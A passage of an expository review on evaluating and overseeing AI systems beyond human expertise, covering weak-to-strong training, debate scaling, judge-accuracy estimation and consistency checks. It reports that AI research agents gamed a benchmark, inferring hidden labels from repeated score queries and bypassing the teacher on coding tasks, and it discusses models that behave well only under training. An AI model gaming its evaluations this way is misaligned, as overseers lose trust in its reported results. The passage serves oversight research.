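The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on the language questions. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when those predictions contradict the teacher. The resulting model usually performed between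 GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several modifications independently, and only a confidence term of this sort showed possible signs of helping consistently.

The poor results on chatbot replies were a discouraging exception, because developers rely on preferences about such replies to train their models. AI agents later made the most striking progress on this same task.

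Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in coding.

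One of the agents' other methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows where such gains can come from. It first asks the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better, using several phrasings and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher's label is on each example and combines the two opinions by Bayes' rule. Suppose that the teacher prefers reply A and is right 60% of the time, while the strong model gives reply B an 80% chance of being better. If their errors are independent, the probability that B is better is

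$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73,$$

so the method trains the student mostly towards B. If the strong model had no preference either way, the probability of A would stay at 60% and the teacher's label would stand.

This dependence on the strong model's initial opinion probably explains why the method later failed on Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers tried it there with Anthropic's production system, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They report that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and they suspect their way of asking for those preferences was too simple.

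The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, so some changed a single answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs against tests and ignored the teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries that used them. Even without tricks, an agent that keeps whichever method scores best is using the correct answers to choose it. Human researchers do the same on a smaller scale. Burns and colleagues say they checked their methods against the correct answers many times while developing them.

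### Easy-to-hard generalization

A weak teacher makes mistakes throughout its labels, but human judges can often label the easy cases correctly and can't label the hard ones at all. Burns and colleagues use the term easy-to-hard generalization for the problem of whether a system that has correct answers only for easy cases can learn to handle hard ones. To simulate this problem, researchers train the system on the easy cases and withhold the answers to the hard ones until the test.

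The danger is that the easy cases fit more than one concept. A program trained only on tumours that any radiologist can see might learn to recognise cancer, or only cancer that a radiologist would notice. Both rules give the right answer on every training scan and differ only on the faint tumours.

In two of their tasks, Wen, Qiu and colleagues made some test questions harder than the training questions. In coding, the training questions ranged from easy to medium, and some test questions ranged from medium-hard to very hard. In mathematics, the harder test questions came from a well-known American competition. The student's labels still came from a weak teacher, so these experiments combine the problem of weak labels with that of harder test questions.

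Doing well on the harder questions was weaker evidence than the researchers had hoped, because shortcuts also worked on those questions. In mathematics, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student always choose it. A test on hard cases exposes a wrong rule only if the rule fails on those cases, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend trying a method on entirely new datasets.

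### How success depends on the capability gap

A single rehearsal tests a method at one gap. To predict what happens at other gaps, Engels and colleagues model how an overseer's skill at a particular game, such as judging debates, depends on general ability. They use ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, as a rough measure of general ability $g$. Skill at the game, $E(g)$, is another Elo rating:

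$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A player whose general ability is below $g_1$ is too weak for extra ability to matter, like a toddler at chess. Above $g_2$, more ability no longer helps, as with someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Between the two, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. The overseer and the system it oversees each have their own curve relating skill to general ability, and the difference between their skill ratings gives the overseer's chance of success.

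In the debate experiments, two models argued opposite sides of a question and a third, which couldn't see the source text, picked the winner. On three of the four sets of questions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. This is hopeful because it suggests that a judge's accuracy depends largely on the judge and does not fall sharply as the debaters improve. But the experiments used only 20 questions from each set. The 51.7% chance of success that Engels and colleagues estimate for a gap of 400 points is also less impressive than a comparison with their other games suggests, since a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time.

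That estimate is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in the study were 274 points apart, so no pair had a gap of 400. The calculation extends the fitted straight lines and assumes that neither curve levels off. If the judges' curve did level off, experiments with weaker judges would not reveal this in advance.

The model also covers the chains of overseers mentioned earlier. Every step has to succeed, so the chances of success at each step are multiplied together. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, $\alpha$ is 1 for both sides, and the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Overseeing it in one step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, while three equal steps succeed 56% of the time together. Splitting the gap helps up to a point, after which the extra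 chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps. In games that favour the overseen system at equal ability, a single step appears to be best. These results assume that failures at different steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues caution that they may not be.

### From the rehearsal to the real case

Testing an evaluation method on questions with known answers is useful only if the result carries over to questions that no expert can mark. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why it might not, both of which make the test too easy.

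The weak judge in a rehearsal may make different mistakes from those people make, which can make a method look better than it would with human judges. A future system will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will be able to predict human judgements well, including the wrong ones. A student that knows radiologists' habits, for example, can easily learn to reproduce their verdicts. GPT-4 had much less opportunity to learn the habits of a GPT-2-level teacher, so copying the teacher's mistakes may have been harder than learning the task. An artificial judge can also make a method look worse than it would with people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate corrected human judges but not the weaker models, so researchers who had tested only models might have discarded a method that works for people.

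The other problem is that the model has probably seen the answers, or something like them. Researchers can score a test of this kind only because people know the subject, and people write about what they know. A method that gets GPT-4 to answer at the level of a human expert relies on text that human experts wrote. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to elicit. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their exam questions, because multiple-choice questions like these are fairly common on the web.

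Cotra offers the main defence of the inference. If the same tools help less capable people match more capable ones in several subjects and at several levels of ability, she sees no particular reason why they should stop working once a model moves from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. This is persuasive for small steps, though it requires more evidence than a study of one group of novices at one level can provide. But the supply of human-written answers ends at the top of human expertise, so the second of Burns and colleagues' problems gives a reason to expect a change at exactly that point. Cotra's argument also barely applies to systems that are far more capable than any expert.

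Some commenters on her post had more fundamental doubts about the approach. One expected the usual failure to be work that looks good to its supervisors but isn't. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but thought that attempts at sandwiching would help researchers find ideas for solving it. Sandwiching detects such work only as long as the system can't fool the experts too. Cotra is unsure how much these experiments would reveal about a system that behaves well only while it is being trained. She expects milder cases of this behaviour to appear first, which would give researchers a chance to study them.

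Researchers can at least test the extrapolation by developing a method on smaller gaps and then applying it unchanged to a larger one. Burns and colleagues did something close to this when they kept GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks out of development, and their methods still worked on GPT-4. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' attempt to move from a four-billion-parameter student to Claude Sonnet 4 failed. Both groups could tell whether their methods worked because they still had an answer key.

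## Estimating accuracy from imperfect judges

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a diagnostic test without a reliable answer key. The gold standard, the procedure that would settle whether a patient has the disease, may be too expensive or too dangerous to use on every patient, or it may not exist. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

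One shortcut is to treat an established test, or a senior doctor, as infallible. Torrance (1994) points out that this generally overstates the errors of junior doctors, because the senior doctor's mistakes count against them. The alternative is to assume that all the judges make mistakes and to estimate how many from the pattern of agreement among them.

### Two tests without a gold standard

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing who has the disease, provided that researchers give both tests to two groups of people and the disease is more common in one group than in the other. The six unknowns are each test's false-positive and false-negative rates and the share of people with the disease in each group. In each group, researchers measure the proportion of people who test positive on both tests,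 on only the first, on only the second, and on neither. These four proportions add up to one, so each group supplies three independent numbers, and the two groups together supply the six needed to solve for the unknowns.

The calculation assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. It also assumes that the tests err independently among people with the same true condition, so the second test is no more likely to miss a patient whom the first test missed than one whom it detected. Hui and Walter consider independence a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated mechanisms, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

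Their own example is less clear-cut, because it compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They estimated that 2.7% of the group from a school district had the disease, compared with 71.7% of the group from a sanatorium. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These estimates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests respectively missed among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. This check covers only missed cases, and the patients came from the same sanatorium study, but it suggests that the method worked here.

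However, the results would always look exactly the same if the sick and the healthy were swapped and both tests were wrong about nearly everyone. Hui and Walter resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the established test is better than chance. That assumption is safe for a test doctors already rely on, but less safe for people judging a more capable system, because they can do worse than chance when the system argues persuasively for wrong answers.

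### Three judges who err independently

With three judges, one group of questions is enough. The calculation is simplest when the questions have yes-or-no answers and each judge is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the judges' accuracies. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, judges 1 and 2 agree at the rate

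$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Let $c_{12} = 2a_{12} - 1$, which is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. Multiplying out gives

$$c_{12} = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1),$$

and the other two pairs have the same form. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ cancels everything to do with judges 2 and 3:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $c_{12} = 0.48$, $c_{13} = 0.32$ and $c_{23} = 0.24$, so $(2p_1 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Taking the negative square root would instead give judge 1 an accuracy of 10%, which is the same ambiguity as before.

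*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave a more general method, intended for people compiling patient records. It handles questions with more than two possible answers and judges who are better at recognising some answers than others. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each judge's error rates as if the guess were correct, uses those rates to calculate how probable each answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Dawid and Skene call this "slow but sure". According to the documentation for Stan, a programming language for statistics, the method extends fairly easily to cases where some judges skip some questions.

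The estimated error rates also improve on a simple vote. Suppose that judge 1 in the example says yes and the other two say no. If yes and no are equally common, the probability of yes is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.49.$$

A majority vote would record a no, although the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

An evaluator could use the same calculation to estimate an AI system's accuracy by treating the system as one of the three judges. Nobody would need to know any of the right answers, but the estimate depends on the judges' errors being independent.

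### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose that all three judges make the same mistake on a tenth of the questions and behave as before on the rest. Judge 1's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. The judges agree on the questions they all get wrong, so their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. With these rates, the formula still gives an accuracy of about 90% for judge 1.

The result is different, and in one way worse, if only judges 1 and 2 share the mistakes while judge 3 remains independent:

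| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share mistakes: true accuracy | 81% | 72% | 63% |
| All three share mistakes: estimate | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| Only 1 and 2 share mistakes: true accuracy | 81% | 72% | 70% |
| Only 1 and 2 share mistakes: estimate | 93% | 81% | 64% |

In the second case, judge 3 gets a lower mark for disagreeing with the others when they are wrong. The same could happen to a system if it knows more than the other two judges and they had the same training.

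More data may not help. Suppose yes and no are equally common among the right answers, both on the shared mistakes and elsewhere. The votes in the first case then follow exactly the pattern that three independent judges with accuracies of 90%, 83% and 74% would produce, so no analysis of the votes alone could tell the two situations apart.

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.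 When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli expresses this loss as an effective number of judges. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Here $\rho$ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise the total above 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But differences in difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained only a small part of the gap.

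### Similarity between models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how this similarity affects judging and whether it grows as models improve. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models will agree often simply by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

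Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions, calculated from the probability each model gives to each option. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always give their chosen option a probability of 1. Independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If these two models agree on 80%, then $\kappa_p = (0.80 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) \approx 0.42$. A value of 0 would mean that they agree as often as independent models would.

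Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured the models' true accuracy, and their similarity to each judge, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so a judge from a different developer may still favor models similar to itself.

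Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues don't establish why. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

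Similarity between models also matters in training. In weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of models, students gained more from teachers whose errors differed from their own. This suggests that teachers pass on some knowledge the students lack, as well as drawing out what they already have. When Goel and colleagues counted the questions that either the teacher or a student trained on correct answers got right, the possible gain rose from 11.2 to 14.1 percentage points. Students could therefore exceed the "strong ceiling" in the usual measure of success.

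More recent evidence fits the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response in 91% to 93% of pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

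The errors of a frontier model and those of a small, openly available one had an average correlation of only 0.07, so adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models together reached 93.3%. A panel chosen to vote well may be bad for estimating error rates. In the three-judge calculation, a mediocre judge who errs independently is more useful than an excellent one who repeats the others' mistakes, though a mediocre judge has to mark more questions.

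Hossain and colleagues also warn that majority votes can become less reliable even as the average correlation falls, if the shared errors are confined to a few judges. They recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, which reintroduces an answer key, although a much smaller one.

### Rankings without trusted answers

An evaluator may be able to rank systems even without trusted answers or any reason to think that the judges err independently. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's. If the judge is perfect, those are the systems' accuracies. If the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, A is right 80% of the time and B 60%. The accuracies depend on the judge's unknown error rates, but A is more accurate in both cases.

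*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that right-or-wrong marking ranks systems correctly if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones and has the same error rates for every system. With three or more grades, such as poor, fair and good, the ranking can be impossible to recover, because the same marks could come from systems in either order, depending on how the judge confuses the grades.

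The requirement of equal error rates often fails for capable systems. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a judge that evaluates systems strictly better than itself by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, while system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, A gives the same wrong answer 10 times and B 5 times. The judge therefore scores A at 90 and B at 85, although B is right more often. The paper proves that under these conditions the judge always reverses the true order.

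### How much a few trusted answers can help

A common remedy is to have experts mark a small random sample of the answers and use it to correct the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 86% of 100,000 answers. On a sample of 200, the judge accepts 85% and experts accept 94%. The judge seems to mark the system down by nine points, so the corrected estimate is 95%. In symbols, if $s$ is the expert's verdict and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the estimate from $N$ answers marked only by the judge and $n$ marked by both is

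$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

This estimate is right on average even if the judge is heavily biased, and it doesn't assume independent errors. Its precision, however, is limited by the small sample. Dorner and colleagues work out how far the judge's verdicts can stretch the experts' labels. If $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', then $n$ expert labels are worth at most

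$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone, however many verdicts the judge supplies. They prove that no unbiased method using only these two sets of verdicts can do better. They then show that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers (and at least half the time), $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge can therefore save at most half of the expert labels.

A good system makes few errors, and a judge no more accurate than the system makes at least as many. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and a judge is wrong about 50 of its answers. Even if the judge caught all 50 of the system's errors, it would also flag 50 right answers. Half of the flagged answers would then be right, and experts would have to mark many of them to discover that. In this favourable case, about 530 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts estimate accuracy as precisely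 as 1,000 expert labels alone. With the judge from the earlier example, who misjudges one in ten right answers and one in ten wrong ones, the evaluator needs about 750.

Dorner and colleagues found savings of this size or smaller in practice. They tested leading models from 2024 as judges on a large multiple-choice exam and on comparisons of chatbot replies. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the judges saved more than half of the labels only when a leading model judged a far weaker one. Letting judges express confidence helped somewhat, but the limit still held when they judged a model better than themselves.

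The factor-of-2 limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the limit is a factor of 20. When experts can mark answers but are expensive, even halving the cost is useful. But if no expert can answer the questions, there is no small trusted sample to use.

### Judges with bounded errors

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't know a judge's error rates but can put limits on them. Let $\theta$ be the share of a system's answers that are wrong, $T$ the chance that the judge flags a wrong answer, and $F$ the chance that the judge flags a right one. The judge flags a share $r = F + (T - F)\theta$ of all answers, so

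$$\theta = \frac{r - F}{T - F}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 20% of the answers, and the evaluator is confident that $T$ lies between 80% and 90% and $F$ between 5% and 10%. The lowest possible value of $\theta$ is $(0.20 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 12.5\%$, and the highest is $(0.20 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05) = 20\%$. The system's accuracy is therefore between 80% and 87.5%. Collecting more verdicts from this judge would give a more precise estimate of $r$ but would not narrow the range much, because most of its width comes from uncertainty about $T$ and $F$.

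*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a single estimate. The method uses a small set of human labels to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. It then finds the values of $\theta$, $T$ and $F$ that best explain all the human and machine verdicts, while keeping $T$ and $F$ within those ranges. This stops a small, unlucky sample from producing absurd error rates. In tests, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with methods that also treat all questions alike. A version that sets separate limits according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where human labels were scarce.

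If the true error rates lie outside the limits, the estimate will be biased. This is a serious risk when an evaluator sets the limits using questions that people can answer and then applies them to questions that people can't, because machine judges do much worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The evaluator can widen the limits to allow for this, but the estimate may then be too imprecise to be useful.

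### Specialists who can only rule out answers

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate a system's accuracy when specialists can only reject wrong options. Each of a question's $K$ options belongs to a different specialist's field. The evaluator picks one specialist at random for each question and asks whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the right answer, and a no rules out one option.

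Because the evaluator picks the specialist at random, the option ruled out is equally likely to be any of the $K - 1$ wrong ones. Suppose the system's accuracy is $A$. It chooses a wrong option with probability $1 - A$, and that option is the one the specialist ruled out with probability $1/(K-1)$. If $r$ is now the rate at which the system chooses the ruled-out option, then $r = (1-A)/(K-1)$, and so

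$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,r.$$

With four options, a system that chooses the ruled-out one 5% of the time has an accuracy of $1 - 3 \times 0.05 = 85\%$.

This estimate is less precise than one based on right answers, because the formula multiplies any sampling error in $r$ by $K - 1$. Matching the precision of $n$ right answers takes $\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$ rejections. For this system, matching 100 right answers takes about 335 rejections. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it would take 7,100.

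The researchers tested the formula on small OpenAI models. The table shows averages over three runs, and the brackets give the typical standard error in percentage points. Both kinds of estimate used 300 labels, or 120 on the graduate science test.

| Test | Whole answer key | Sample of right answers | Sample of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) |
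| Broad academic questions | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) |
| Graduate science questions | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) |

Combining the estimates from both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise one, gave smaller standard errors than either estimate alone. Scores based on rejections also guided an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests.

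These experiments used rejections generated from existing answer keys, not made by specialists, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably real specialists would rule options out. If even 2% of the ruled-out options were correct, the estimate for the system with 85% accuracy would fall to about 80%.

The procedure also requires every specialist to give a definite answer about their own field. If they all could, asking all of them would reveal the right answer to every question, and the method would only save labour. On harder questions, some specialists will be unsure, and if the evaluator drops their replies, the ruled-out option is no longer equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 85%, and whenever it errs, it picks the most plausible wrong option. If specialists reject only the other two wrong options, the system never chooses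 a ruled-out option and its estimated accuracy is 100%. If they always reject the most plausible one, the estimate is 55%. The first case seems more likely in practice, because a wrong option that a capable system picks will often be hard for a specialist to reject.

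## Checking answers against one another

To rule out an option, a specialist has to know something about the right answer. An evaluator can catch some errors with less knowledge by using a *consistency check*, which tests whether a system gives two answers that cannot both be true. For example, a radiologist who can't see a faint tumour still knows that turning the scan upside down doesn't change whether the patient has cancer. If the program answers "cancer" for a scan and "clear" for the same scan upside down, at least one answer is wrong.

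Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the idea a general form. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be some inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the right answers, which nobody knows. The evaluator looks for a relation $P$ among inputs and a relation $Q$ among answers such that

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

For the scans, $P$ means "these are the same scan in two orientations" and $Q$ means "these are the same diagnosis". The judge must be able to check both relations but doesn't need to know any of the $y_i$. If $P$ holds and the system's answers violate $Q$, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

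When the answers are probabilities, a violation also sets a minimum size for the error. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to the event not happening. The correct probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$ for some $p$, so the two errors are $|0.6 - p|$ and $|0.5 - (1-p)| = |p - 0.5|$. Whatever $p$ is, these add up to at least 0.1, so at least one of them is 0.05 or more. Either answer could be exactly right, but both could also be far off, because the check sets no maximum. If $p$ were 0.9, for example, the errors would be 0.3 and 0.4.

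### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where machines are already far better than any human judge. They tested whether Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), follows four rules that a beginner can check. Swapping White's and Black's situations should not change the rating. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either, provided there are no pawns and no castling. Playing the only legal move should also leave the rating the same. Finally, playing the move that the engine recommends should hardly change the rating.

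| Rule | Positions | Ratings differed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but sometimes drastic. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, an engine with a different design, also failed some checks of every kind.

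How an evaluator searches for violations matters as much as the rules. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the ratings disagree more, the share of rotated boards whose ratings differed by more than 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. As systems improve, random testing will probably find fewer of the remaining errors.

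They also asked two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events years in the future. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the answer. The forecast for the men's 100-metre record should never be higher for a later year. $P(A \mid B)\,P(B)$ should equal $P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, because both are the probability that $A$ and $B$ happen. The table gives the share of tests with a violation above 0.2 on that check's own scale from 0 to 1.

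| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation in the models' replies explained less than a fifth of the large violations on the rewording check. The stronger model did much better on the simple checks but only slightly better on the hardest one. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its rate of large negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate of large rewording failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They take this as slight evidence that a system can improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

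Their third subject was law, where the right answer may be disputed or unobservable. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether the suspect would have reoffended on bail. But a longer criminal record should not help a suspect get bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail and then granted it after the researchers made the record worse. A smaller model, trained to recognise human rights violations in court cases, stayed consistent when the researchers reworded a random fact of the case. When they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

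The language models in these experiments are now outdated, and their failure rates are no guide to current systems. The method also has limits that don't depend on the model. A violation proves an error only if the judge is right about $P$, and an automatic rewording may subtly change the question. Fluri and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand but accept that they may have missed some changes in meaning. Forecasts can also affect what they predict, as when a forecast that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money. In such cases, two different forecasts could each be right if people acted on them, and these checks don't allow for that.

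### Putting a price on inconsistency

Fluri and colleagues used a different scale for each check, so violations are hard to add up across checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every violation by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by buying and selling at the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves the price of a claim from $q$ to $r$ earns $\ln(r/q)$ dollars if the claim turns out true and $\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}$ if it turns out false.

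In the example with 0.6 and 0.5, the trader's best choice is to move the prices to about 0.5505 and 0.4495. If the event happens, the trader loses a little on the first claim and gains slightly more on the second. If it doesn't, the first gains more than the second loses. The profit is about one cent either way. In general, if the forecaster gives $a$ to an event and $b$ to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

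$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right),$$

which is zero when $a + b = 1$. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the formula gives a profit of nearly six cents, because the difference between a 1% chance and an 11% chance is much larger in terms of betting odds.

Paleka and colleagues used this measure to test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models and compared the violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 written from news articles, all with known outcomes. A correlation near 1 in the table means forecasters with fewer violations were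 also more accurate.

| Measure compared with the Brier score | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency over all ten checks predicted accuracy slightly better than an ordinary exam did. The conditional check predicted it far better than either, while the negation check was useless or worse on the news questions. A plausible reason is that a forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50% to everything. That policy fails the conditional check because it gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ on one side and 0.5 on the other. The evidence is limited because Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate for unrelated reasons.

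Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its forecasts with the prices that the trader would set. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. They warn that a model trained on consistency could likewise learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better.

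### Later forecasters

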